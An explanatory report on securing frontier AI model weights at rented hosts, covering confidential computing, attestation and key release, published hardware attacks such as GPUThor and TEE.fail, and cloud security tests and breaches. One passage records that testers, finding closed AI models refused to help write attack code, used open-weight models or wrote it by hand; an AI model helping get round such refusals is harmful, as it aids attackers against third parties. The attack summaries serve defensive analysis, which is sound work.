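6. The key service checks the attestation. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the loader has the private key that can open it.
7. The loader copies the encrypted weights from Lambda's storage, decrypts them, and sends them through the encrypted channel into the GPU's memory.

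The GPU can't access the virtual machine's protected memory, so the CPU and GPU pass data through a shared area called a *bounce buffer*. Anyone on the server can read the bounce buffer, but it contains only encrypted data. Each message carries a tag that reveals tampering, and both ends count the messages, so the receiver rejects an old message that an intruder has recorded and resent.

Attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down Claude's answers, but it shows only what software the machine started with. A loader with a bug will pass the check every time, and an attacker can exploit the bug an hour after startup.

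Even if every step works, Anthropic still has to trust several companies:

| Party | What the design keeps from it | What Anthropic still relies on it for |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda | Unencrypted weights in the processor's and GPU's memory | Running the machines and protecting them from advanced physical attacks |
| Hut 8 | The same | Controlling who enters the hall and keeping the power on |
| Nvidia | Unencrypted weights, unless it builds in a way to read them | Secure GPUs and firmware, well-guarded signing keys and accurate attestation |
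| AMD | Unencrypted weights, unless it builds in a way to read them | Processors that isolate the virtual machine, and well-guarded signing keys |
| Anthropic's own staff | Depends on who can approve a loader or change the key service's rules | A loader that doesn't leak and strict rules for the key service |

The AI company Cohere sells a product with a similar structure. Cohere's *Security Model* says the customer doesn't have to trust Cohere or the cloud provider to keep prompts and answers private. It also says some of the low-level firmware is closed source. Attestation proves that this firmware is genuine and identifies its version, but the customer can't inspect it.

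### Three generations of Nvidia's protection

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs and has extended it in each generation since. The table compares Hopper and Blackwell with the current Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that works as a single computer.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 main processors |
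| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Maker of the main processor | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | Nvidia |

Each Hopper GPU protected its own memory, but the weights and intermediate results crossed the links between GPUs unencrypted. Nvidia's system protected groups of at most eight Hopper H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory between them. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, so it couldn't fit in the largest protected group.

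Nvidia says Rubin protects the whole rack as one unit. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* adds that the rack encrypts data on every internal connection. Traffic between racks needs separate protection, and Nvidia sells networking software that it says can encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second.

Confidential computing also slows some work down. Nvidia claims that chips using it can reach up to 98% of normal performance. Slides from the cloud software company Nutanix give a slowdown of 0 to 7% for a large model answering questions steadily, but 45 to 70% for "load-heavy" work. Nutanix advises customers to measure their own workloads. A company that often moves models between machines could lose much more performance than the 2% in Nvidia's best case.

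Nvidia announced a version of its confidential computing called Confidential Bare Metal on October 21, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. It's meant for companies that develop frontier models and run them on dedicated servers at cloud providers and neoclouds, and it suits those that don't want a host's hypervisor underneath their software. Nvidia says the AI company operates and verifies the environment itself and doesn't have to trust the infrastructure provider. Nvidia also cautions that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

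Outside researchers have had trouble checking such claims. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from scattered and incomplete documents. Only the driver's kernel module was open source, so the paper offers informed guesses about some of the other components. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study, also calls the system hard to inspect. Its slides say that Nvidia's system protects bulk data, "but not always the context around it". For example, the study found that the main processor and the GPU encrypted the contents of certain control messages but not the data describing the message queue.

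Both research groups reported their findings to Nvidia, and the 2026 group still calls the technology a major step forward. Their work is useful evidence about how the system behaves, but neither group had an auditor's access to Nvidia's source code and chip designs. The descriptions of Rubin and Confidential Bare Metal come from Nvidia or from press coverage of its announcements.

### Checking the SL5 draft against Nvidia's documents

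Thiergart and colleagues say that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on the main processor's trusted execution environment. Nertney and Mandakolathur largely confirm this. Their design requires an Intel or AMD processor with confidential computing, and the driver that controls the GPU runs inside the virtual machine. An intruder who broke the processor's protection could take over the driver and send commands to the GPU. But the GPU checks its own firmware without the processor, so it depends on the processor mainly to protect the customer's data and programs.

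Rubin keeps the same basic arrangement but replaces the Intel or AMD processor with Nvidia's own, called Vera. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, Nvidia says Vera's confidential computing feature makes a rack-wide TEE possible. An AI company has one fewer chipmaker to trust, but a stolen signing key or a design mistake at Nvidia could affect both the processor and the GPU.

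The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that can block host access on their own. It cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and the main processor doesn't have to be trusted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar option for key release, in which only the accelerator can use the key and the main processor passes along data it can't read.

Nvidia promises protection against "basic" physical attacks, so Thiergart and colleagues are also too broad when they say that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Nvidia's example of a basic attack is an *interposer*, a device inserted between a chip and its memory, or on the link between the processor and the GPU, to record the data passing through. Nvidia excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks, but the white paper doesn't define the boundary between the two, which laboratory attacks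 have since tested.

The correction makes little difference for SL5, because an attacker with $1 billion can afford sophisticated equipment. It matters more for lower levels, where the attacker might be a bribed technician with a cheap device. Guards at Lambda and Hut 8 would still have to stop any attack that Nvidia considers out of scope.

### Anthropic's design for keeping weights from a host

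Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic wrote their paper about running models for users, not training them. They assume that an attacker controls every machine and network outside the trusted execution environment (TEE). The host can store the encrypted weights and start the loader, but it never receives the decryption key. Both the AI company and the host can read the loader's code to check that it doesn't leak secrets.

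They also have to check that the program running on the server matches that code. If Lambda built the loader alone, Anthropic couldn't be sure that Lambda hadn't added a way to copy the weights, and Lambda would have the same worry about its customers' data if Anthropic built it alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a *reproducible build*, in which each party compiles the code separately and should get an identical result. The key service also has to stop accepting old loaders, or a thief could start one with a known flaw and request the key.

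The paper compares three places to put the key service:

- **At the host:** This is the most convenient choice, since cloud providers already offer key services that can check attestation. But the host could technically bypass its own rules and use the key. A thief who took over Anthropic's administrator account could also change the rules.
- **On Anthropic's own machine:** The host can't change the rules, but Anthropic has to build a secure key service, connect it over an outside network, and check the attestation correctly.
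- **Inside the TEE:** The key never leaves the protected environment. The paper says RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, but some TEEs have no permanent storage, which makes it hard to keep a key there.

A strong TEE helps little if the host also controls the key, as in the first option. For example, an AI company could run its model on Nitro but keep both the encrypted weights and their key in its Amazon account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that someone who took over the administrator account could then decrypt the weights after "a simple policy edit".

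For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. In a large cluster, machines fail and restart every day, so the service would probably have to come online often. An AI company could reduce the risk by limiting how many servers can receive the key at once.

The paper also considers only a single accelerator and leaves out the links between accelerators. This is a large omission because a frontier model usually needs many accelerators. Nvidia has since announced encrypted links for a whole rack. For accelerators without built-in confidential computing, the paper suggests a connection to the main processor's TEE, but warns that data passing between the two would be unencrypted and that the arrangement would be "not airtight".

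That warning matters to Anthropic because it also runs Claude on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which Nvidia's protection can't cover. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1, says that Google's TPUs don't yet support confidential computing and that weights are only as safe as the weakest chip or site that holds them. A newsletter is weak evidence about what Google can do internally, but the second point holds regardless, because a thief would look for the least protected copy.

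### Who says they use it

Pattern Labs and Anthropic present their system as a design and don't say that Anthropic runs Claude on it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts with about 70% confidence that both Anthropic and OpenAI will launch systems of this type by mid-2027. The author thinks Anthropic is probably building one.

Other companies already use the technology, mostly to keep users' conversations private:

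- Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI features for its devices, uses Blackwell GPUs in Google Cloud, according to Nvidia. Apple and Google built the models together.
- Meta runs WhatsApp's AI features on AMD processors and H100 GPUs in confidential mode, according to Code Like Girl's *How WhatsApp Built Cloud AI Without Breaking Its Biggest Promise?*, a secondhand account.
- Cohere sells the product described earlier. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says the customer's software checks the server before it sends any data, and refuses to connect if the check fails.

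Protecting users' conversations involves many of the same engineering problems as protecting model weights, but a company can protect conversations and still leave the weights exposed, for example if the cloud provider stores an unencrypted copy of them. Cohere's stated goal covers prompts and answers, not weights.

The closest example for weights is a partnership between the computer maker Dell and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm. Nvidia says they use its technology on Blackwell GPUs to protect the weights of SpaceXAI's models on business customers' premises. Protecting Claude from Lambda is a similar problem, since someone else controls the building and servers. But Nvidia is describing its own customers, and it gives no details of the key service or of any outside audit.

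The published evidence supports using confidential computing to reduce the number of people at a host who can read a model. It doesn't show that any frontier company has protected every copy of its best model this way. Engineers at hosts and chipmakers have to do much of the work needed to protect every copy, including turning on the feature across large fleets, fixing firmware and keeping attestation working when machines fail.

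### Shared roots of trust and chip location

Customers can't inspect most of the hardware that these systems depend on. Since 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have been working on a partial remedy called Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that designers can build into processors and accelerators. Outsiders can examine its circuit design and firmware, and fixing a flaw in the shared design can help several companies at once. An open design still doesn't prove that a factory made a particular chip correctly, and Caliptra covers only a small part of each chip.

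A chip's built-in identity can also help show where it is, which matters to governments trying to stop smuggling. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. In the US, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips and reports of chips that end up in the wrong place. In August 2025, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, objected to mandatory backdoors and remote "kill switches" in chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. He distinguished these from optional software that the owner controls, and in December Nvidia said it had built an optional location service. Such a service wouldn't stop someone from copying weights at an approved data center. But an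 AI company could refuse to release a key to a server that had moved, which would make it harder to steal a machine and attack it elsewhere.

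## What laboratory attacks on AI chips and protected computing have found

Guards at a data center have to stop the attacks that the chips can't, so it matters what those attacks are. University researchers have been looking for them by attacking machines they own or rent. Since 2025 they have corrupted the memory of Nvidia GPUs, extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors, and shown that an attested connection can end at the wrong computer. Researchers at cloud companies have also found serious flaws in the chipmakers' products, usually with the chipmakers' help.

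### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed closely together in rows. Reading one row over and over makes charge leak in the rows beside it, until a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. This effect, called *Rowhammer*, lets an attacker change data that the operating system would not let them change. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

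*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. The University of Toronto team used an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. Their test scenario assumed an attacker who is an ordinary customer with no special privileges and takes turns with the victim on the same GPU. They flipped a total of eight bits in the four sections of memory they hammered.

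Flipping a single bit can destroy a model's accuracy. Lin and colleagues attacked image-recognition models whose weights were 16-bit numbers, each with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes 655. One such flip in each of five models cut their accuracy from 57–80% to around 0.1%. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect.

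This is crude sabotage, and an AI company would quickly notice a model that gets everything wrong. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier work that planted backdoors in models by flipping bits, which is closer to what a saboteur of a frontier model would want. But a backdoor requires flips in particular places, whereas the GPUHammer team moved the victim's data around at random until a flip did damage.

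Nvidia recommended turning on *error-correcting code* (ECC). With ECC, the card stores a few extra bits with the data so it can repair one flipped bit in each small chunk and detect two. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes a July 2025 notice in which Nvidia pointed out that ECC had stopped the attack in the Toronto team's tests.

ECC takes up about 6% of the A6000's memory and slows the card by up to 10%, so some owners leave it off. *GPUBreach* (2026), a follow-up study, found two cloud providers renting out such cards with ECC off by default. It also showed that bit flips can give an attacker control of the whole machine, which is worse than spoiling a model. The researchers did this by corrupting the GPU's *page tables*, which record where each program's data sits in memory.

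### How GPUThor got past error correction

Modern memory chips refresh the neighbors of heavily used rows to prevent bit flips. Attackers use decoy rows to draw these refreshes away from the row they are using to cause flips. Earlier GPU attacks accessed each decoy as often as that row, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to concentrate accesses on it. On the A6000, bit flips per gigabyte rose from 16 with GPUHammer to about 114,000.

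News reports said that the time needed to take over a machine had fallen from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes. Those figures are correct, but they come from one A6000 with ECC turned off. The other cards in the same test varied a lot:

| Card, with ECC off | GPUHammer's method | GPUThor's method |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| RTX A5000 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
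| RTX A4000 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |

The new method saved time almost entirely in preparation, mainly in the search for a bit that flips in a useful place. The takeover itself took less than 20 seconds with either method. The old attack was already fast on the A5000, which happened to have very weak memory.

The team could test the attack with ECC on only on the A6000 in its own lab, because the cloud provider renting out the other three cards didn't let customers enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* is therefore wrong to say that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on. On the A6000, the attacker needed about four days to map the weak spots without setting off the card's defenses, then less than two minutes to take over. ECC is no longer a complete defense, but it still turns a one-minute job into a four-day one,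 which is worth losing some memory and speed.

ECC failed in two ways. Across the four sections of memory they hammered, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct. The card stops every program after such an error, but this took about 10 milliseconds, long enough to use the corrupted data. The researchers also caused one triple flip, which ECC treated as a single flip, changing the data to another wrong value without stopping any programs.

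A part of the server called the *IOMMU* restricts how much of the server's memory a device such as a GPU can reach. Errors that ECC detected gave the researchers control of the server only when the IOMMU was off. With the IOMMU on, they relied on the triple flip. One triple flip on one card proves that the takeover is possible, but is little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

Crashing the card was much easier. With ECC on, hammering forced a reset about once an hour, which Lin and colleagues estimate would make a cloud server lose 5.5 hours a day. The Hacker News reports one reset every two hours. After 18 hours of hammering, the A6000 had used up the spare rows in one section of its memory and flagged itself as eligible for a warranty replacement.

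Nvidia published new advice in August 2026 but no patch, and a driver update can't fully solve the problem. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, Nvidia now recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, watching for unusual memory errors, reviewing who shares a GPU, and choosing data-center cards where security matters more. Lin and colleagues think the lasting remedies are stronger error correction and better defenses built into future memory, which only chipmakers and memory makers can provide.

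Until then, cloud providers' staff have to turn on the settings and watch the error counts. The counts don't reliably reveal an attack. Lin and colleagues found that the card largely stops counting corrected errors after a few thousand, and that the triple bit flip looked like a successful repair.

### Whether data-center GPUs are vulnerable

The four vulnerable cards all use GDDR6 memory. The accelerators in frontier clusters mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and none of these experiments flipped a bit in it. GPUHammer failed on the A100, an older data-center GPU with HBM, and GPUThor failed on the A30, which also has HBM. GPUThor also failed on some data-center cards with GDDR6, including the A10, L4 and L40. Lin and colleagues don't list the H100 or any newer HBM card among those they tested.

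A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, especially when the researchers designed it around a different kind of memory. For example, the 2026 experiment produced about 7,000 times as many flips on the A6000 as the 2025 one. Some HBM chips also correct single flips internally, which may have hidden flips from the researchers. *GPUBreach* notes that Nvidia's 2025 notice suggested several generations of GPU might be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell.

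The Next Web relays a report that the takeover "can still work" on the A100. *GPUThor* says, more narrowly, that the A100 has the same class of error correction, so a triple flip would get past it too, but nobody has shown one on an A100.

A frontier developer also shares its GPUs with fewer other customers. If Anthropic rents whole servers from Lambda, no other customer can use GPUHammer against the memory in those servers. Nvidia's confidential computing also rules out GPUHammer's attack on another customer, because it assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine. The remaining danger is untrusted code that the developer runs itself, such as a downloaded package or a program written by an AI agent.

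### Reading server memory with a $1,000 device

An attacker who can open a server can also record the traffic between its processor and memory. *TEE.fail*, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed in October 2025, did this with an interposer. The researchers built theirs from off-the-shelf parts for less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

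The recorded traffic is encrypted, but SC Media explains that Intel's and AMD's encryption is deterministic. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can tell when a value repeats without knowing what it is. The researchers used these patterns to work out secret keys inside both companies' TEEs, including the keys that sign attestation reports, some of them from fully updated machines.

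An attestation key can be more useful to a thief than the data on one server. With stolen keys, the researchers ran AI workloads on Nvidia GPUs without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation check. In the Texas example, a thief with such a key could send Anthropic's key service a convincing report from an unprotected machine and ask for the key to the weights. The thief might not have to enter Lambda's hall, since in principle the attestation key could come from a server the thief bought for the purpose. Anthropic could block that by releasing the key to the weights only to machines whose identities it had already recorded.

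Battering RAM and WireTap, two attacks published a few weeks before TEE.fail, used similar devices on the older DDR4 memory. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* presents all three as evidence that chipmakers and their customers have promised too much.

Neither Intel nor AMD planned to release a fix for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. A full fix would presumably have to change how the processor encrypts memory, which would require new chips. Nvidia's promise to resist interposers covers its own GPUs, but the TEE.fail device was attached to the memory of an Intel or AMD processor. A customer with Hopper or Blackwell GPUs needs both the GPU and the processor to be secure, and so gets the weaker of the two companies' guarantees.

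For that reason, TEE.fail applies to AI clusters more directly than GPUThor does. The main obstacle is that the attacker has to install hardware in a server, as SecurityWeek notes. Repair technicians have that access every day. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a monthly search for hidden devices, but it could miss an interposer installed and removed between searches. A host could reduce the risk by controlling who repairs which machine and inspecting each server before it goes back into service.

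### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Attestation shows that a genuine protected machine exists somewhere. The customer also needs to know that this machine is the one at the other end of the connection. *Attested TLS* is meant to show both by adding attestation to TLS, the standard method of encrypting internet connections.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues checked several versions of attested TLS with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. They found that an attacker could present a genuine machine's attestation while the customer's connection ended somewhere else. Sardar's slides (2026) list weaknesses both in designs that attest before the two computers set up a connection and in those that attest during the setup.

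The press reported the flaw in July 2026, but Sardar and two colleagues had presented it to a standards group in January, according to *TLS and TEEs* by Cocos AI, which makes one of the affected products. The others included Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp's AI features, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, the abstract of a talk on the research, also lists Intel's version of attested TLS as affected.

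The attack is hard to start. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697*, a software-flaw database entry for Cocos AI's product, says the attacker must first extract the connection's temporary private key, which is supposed to stay inside the protected machine. Someone who can do that could presumably read that machine's data anyway, but the flaw lets the damage spread beyond it. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes how a connection meant for a sound server can silently go to a compromised one. A single badly guarded machine could therefore endanger customers who never chose to use it.

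*Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), an IETF draft by Sardar, lists 14 published reports of the flaw across different products and rates three of them critical. It compares their severity scores with that of Heartbleed, a notorious TLS flaw from 2014. The comparison makes the new flaw look worse than it is, because an attacker could exploit Heartbleed from anywhere on the internet without first stealing a key.

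Vendors could fix this flaw in software, and several acted quickly. An August version of the IETF draft records that in July one proposed standard was withdrawn and Edgeless Systems published a warning. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, describes how Cocos AI rebuilt its protocol so that each attestation belongs to one particular connection. The standards work is shifting toward attestation after the connection is established, according to a post on Google Cloud Community.

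Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the successful software fixes support its view.

The key service that Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed is less vulnerable to a simple diversion, because only the attested loader can open the key the service sends. That holds only if the attestation covers the loader's temporary public key and the matching private key never leaks, since a thief with the private key could open the service's key without diverting anything.

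### How much of a theft the experiments cover

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the target, worked at their own pace, and had no guards or security team to avoid. None copied a frontier model from a working cluster. The table shows how much a thief would still have to do after repeating each result.

| Attack | What the attacker needs first | What the researchers achieved | What a thief would still need |
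|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Code running on a shared GPU with ECC off | Ruined image-recognition models | A different attack, since this one copies nothing |
| GPUThor | Code running on a workstation GPU | Control of the server | The same success on the GPUs that hold the model, and a way to send the weights out |
| TEE.fail | Hands-on access to a server | Attestation keys | The encrypted weights, and a key service that accepts the thief's machine |
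| Connection diversion | A private key from inside a protected machine | A proof that diversion is possible | A product that still has the flaw, and control of the network path |

Stealing the weights also requires finding the right machines and moving terabytes of data unnoticed. Laboratory experiments don't test a host's monitoring, guards or bandwidth limits, so they can't show how likely a theft is.

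Published laboratory attacks can also make theft look harder than it is. University teams have small budgets and publish what they find, while a state agency can spend far more and keep its methods secret. The best public attack is therefore a minimum estimate of what the strongest attackers can do. TEE.fail raised that minimum considerably by showing that one dishonest technician could carry out an attack that had seemed to require $170,000 of equipment.

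### Flaws that cloud companies' researchers found

Google's and Microsoft's confidential virtual machines depend on Intel and AMD processors, so Google and Microsoft have a strong reason to check the processors' security. Their reviews of Intel's TDX are the clearest examples of a cloud provider's security staff removing weaknesses for everyone who uses a chip.

Google Project Zero (2023) and Google's cloud security team examined the first version of TDX with Intel's engineers before its release. In nine months they considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten vulnerabilities, according to SoS-VO's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*. Intel fixed nine in the code and changed its developer guidance to address the tenth.

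Microsoft also worked with Intel to review version 1.5 of Intel TDX before its release. *Intel and Microsoft joint security review of Intel TDX 1.5* (IPAS_Security) describes several months of work that ended with a joint hackathon. Intel's technical report lists six vulnerabilities.

Google then reviewed version 1.5 in 2025, after Intel had released it, and found five more vulnerabilities. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one let a host fully compromise a protected virtual machine. The other four could leak confidential memory from the Intel software that manages those machines. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

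Much of the risk came from features that cloud providers want because they have to maintain large fleets. Version 1.5 of TDX lets a provider move a running virtual machine to another server, for example to repair the first one. That feature and one other added 34,862 lines of code to the part of TDX that has to be trustworthy, and every such feature gives reviewers more to check.

The reviews found 21 vulnerabilities in one Intel product. Google's 2025 review took five months, and its report has five authors. The fixes also protect customers of Google's competitors. A security engineer securing one AI company's own systems rarely helps so many others.

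The value of one more reviewer is harder to estimate. Someone else, perhaps an academic, might have found the same flaws later, since the code Google reviewed was public. Google also used its Gemini models to look for flaws, and *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) quotes an Intel engineer who says the company is considering similar methods for its own reviews. A human reviewer may add less as AI tools get better at finding flaws. But Google found a way to break TDX completely in a version that Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed, so there were still serious flaws to find.

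Swidowski and colleagues at Google had no access to the source code of the component that checks whether a server's hardware is set up correctly. They also left out attacks that reveal secrets through patterns of memory use. Later university researchers would have no better access to Intel's closed code, so reviewing it is a job for Intel's own staff.

Google researchers later helped study one of the omitted attacks. In *TDXRay*, they and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and the German research center CISPA showed that a malicious host could infer sensitive data by watching how a protected virtual machine uses shared parts of the processor. Intel responds in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance for code inside the TEE. That leaves the work to whoever writes the code, which for model weights is usually the AI company.

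In February 2025, Google researchers also reported that AMD processors used a weak method to check the signatures on *microcode*, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, an attacker could load malicious microcode on machines using AMD's confidential computing. That undermines the processor's root of trust. AMD has since released updates that fix the flaw.

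A chipmaker's fix protects only the servers on which it is installed. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) described further TDX flaws that could let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google had already updated its servers, and most customers didn't have to do anything. Intel's attestation reports include a version number for each security component, so customers can check whether a host has installed such an update. An AI company's key service should refuse to release keys to any server with an old version, because a dishonest host could leave a machine unpatched and use the flaws to steal model weights.

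## What security tests and breaches at AI clouds show

Hosts also leave machines unpatched without meaning any harm. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, tested AI clouds from April to July 2026 for its ranking of providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how the testers reached other customers' data on some of these clouds, and on one could run their own code on another customer's machines. They used only flaws that were already public, in some cases for more than three years.

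### How SemiAnalysis ran the test

Twenty-five providers gave SemiAnalysis a total of 32 clusters for extensive testing. The testers had the same access as an ordinary paying customer. They mostly did routine checks, comparing the version of each installed program with the oldest version that has all the known fixes, and reviewing the settings. On some clouds they also built working attacks to show the provider that a flaw was real.

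The testers used AI models with the usual safety restrictions on. The leading closed models often refused to help, so the testers wrote most of the attack code by hand or with open-weight models. A moderately skilled criminal could have done the same. SL2 on RAND's scale is meant to stop roughly that kind of attacker.

The table shows where isolation between customers failed. A *container* packages a program and keeps it separate from others on the same operating system. *InfiniBand* is a fast network that often links the servers in a cluster and uses several kinds of key to keep customers apart.

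| Layer | Mistake by the provider | What another customer could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Management plane | BMC network left open | Information about other customers' machines |
| Cluster network | InfiniBand keys missing or wrong | Names of other customers' machines, 532 entries in one case |
| Storage | Access rules not enforced properly | Information about other customers' storage |
| Monitoring | One key that reads every customer's records | Logs and usage figures |
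| Containers | Outdated container software | Full control of the machine underneath |
| Container management | Control software shared between customers | Other customers' data and, on one cloud, their machines |

Most of these mistakes exposed information about customers' work rather than the work itself. On one cloud, the monitoring dashboard showed each customer only its own figures, but the key the dashboard used could read everyone's. The testers could see how busy other customers' GPUs were, their project names, and how many requests their models were answering. The customers included banks, research institutions and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the ten largest economies. This information would help a thief choose which machines to attack.

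The worst result came from several ordinary mistakes on the same cloud. The provider had customers share the software that manages containers, against its maker's advice. Everything installed on the cluster was at least two years out of date, and a control program on each server was reachable from the public internet. The testers found three possible ways to take over another customer's machines. They built an attack using one of them in an afternoon and tried it on a second account the provider had set up for them, rather than a real customer's account.

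One customer on that cloud runs open-weight models for the public, so its weights were not secret. But anyone who exploited the flaw could have read its users' questions and perhaps changed the answers. Many programmers let AI agents run commands without checking them first, so a changed answer could have put malicious code on their computers. If an AI company had kept secret weights on the same cloud, an attacker could have stolen those too.

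### What the numbers leave open

Nanos and colleagues use the word "most" in their title but never say how many of the 25 providers failed any particular check. They describe the problems as occurring at "one provider" or "multiple providers", so readers can't work out how likely an AI company is to encounter one of these flaws at a randomly chosen host.

The sample is also a small part of the market by number. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* says SemiAnalysis was tracking 209 providers in late 2025 (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025). The 25 in the sample also knew they were about to be rated, which could have made the results better than usual, if they tidied up first, or worse, if they rushed. One provider blamed a missing InfiniBand key on its rush to get the machines to SemiAnalysis before it had finished setting them up. Paying customers are in a hurry too, so I wouldn't dismiss the finding on those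 grounds.

SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found, how to reproduce it and how to fix it, and gave each one 90 days. When a provider was slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis also told that provider's investors and its current and prospective customers. By the time the article came out, every provider had either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify one. The provider whose dashboard exposed the intelligence agency fixed the problem in less than a week. The provider with the shared control software needed several reminders over a few months, although the fix was mainly an upgrade.

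### Why frontier companies rent whole machines

Frontier AI companies rarely buy the kind of service that failed worst. Nanos and colleagues say these companies rent *bare metal*, whole servers without the provider's hypervisor. They also insist on strict access rules and generally limit the provider to read-only access to its own systems. Because no other customer shares the server, an attacker can't reach the weights by escaping from another customer's container.

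A customer elsewhere in the building could still get onto other shared equipment, such as a management network, storage system or InfiniBand network, if it is badly separated. The provider's own credentials are another danger. On one of the clusters with faulty InfiniBand settings, a single provider key gave full administrator rights on every server. Someone who stole a key like that could reach unprotected weights without breaking any isolation.

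Bare metal adds a security problem with the network card. Cloud providers keep customers' networks apart with Nvidia's BlueField cards, which are small computers with their own processors, memory and operating system. By default, the card accepts commands from whoever administers the server. On a rented bare-metal server, the administrator is the customer, whose access the card is supposed to restrict. SemiAnalysis had checked only a handful of providers for this problem but found at least one server where the card was open to the customer.

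A customer who tampered with such a card could leave altered software on it for the next customer. Reinstalling the server's software doesn't change the software on the card, just as it doesn't remove malicious firmware. The host's engineers can prevent this by switching the card to a stricter mode that Nvidia offers and by reinstalling the card's software between customers. An AI company renting the server would have trouble checking that they had done so.

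### A known flaw in Nvidia's container software

Some of the outdated software that SemiAnalysis found came from Nvidia. In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. Part of the toolkit runs with administrator rights before a container starts, and it accepted settings from the container's author. A malicious container could use this to run code on the host machine. Wiz named the flaw NVIDIAScape, and Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8.

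In 2026 the SemiAnalysis testers used the same flaw to escape from containers at several providers. Each time they ended up inside a virtual machine, a second barrier that they didn't try to break out of. If a provider had relied on containers alone, nothing would have separated an attacker who escaped from its other customers.

Nvidia's engineers could have caught the flaw before release. Wiz's researchers found it before any known attack, but neither company could install the update on cloud providers' servers. The providers that failed the test had not done this routine maintenance.

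### The break-in at South Korea's AI data center

In a more recent case, an intruder got past the second barrier as well. NHN Cloud runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which handles AI work for about 200 institutions and businesses. On December 6, 2026, the company announced that an attacker had used a flaw in an Nvidia GPU driver to get into a container there. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) dates the first attempt to the early morning of November 29.

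NHN Cloud then found malicious software on some of its hypervisors. Some virtual machines on those servers had communicated with outside addresses. The company hasn't explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors, as KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) points out. NHN Cloud also hasn't identified the flaw or the driver version.

Whose work would have prevented the break-in depends on those missing details. If Nvidia had already released a fix, NHN Cloud's maintenance staff could have installed it. If the flaw was new, only Nvidia's engineers, or an outside researcher who found it before the attacker did, could have kept the attacker out. NHN Cloud could still have limited the damage. It canceled credentials that might have leaked and shut down part of an operations tool that the attacker had compromised, so the management plane seems to have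 been involved.

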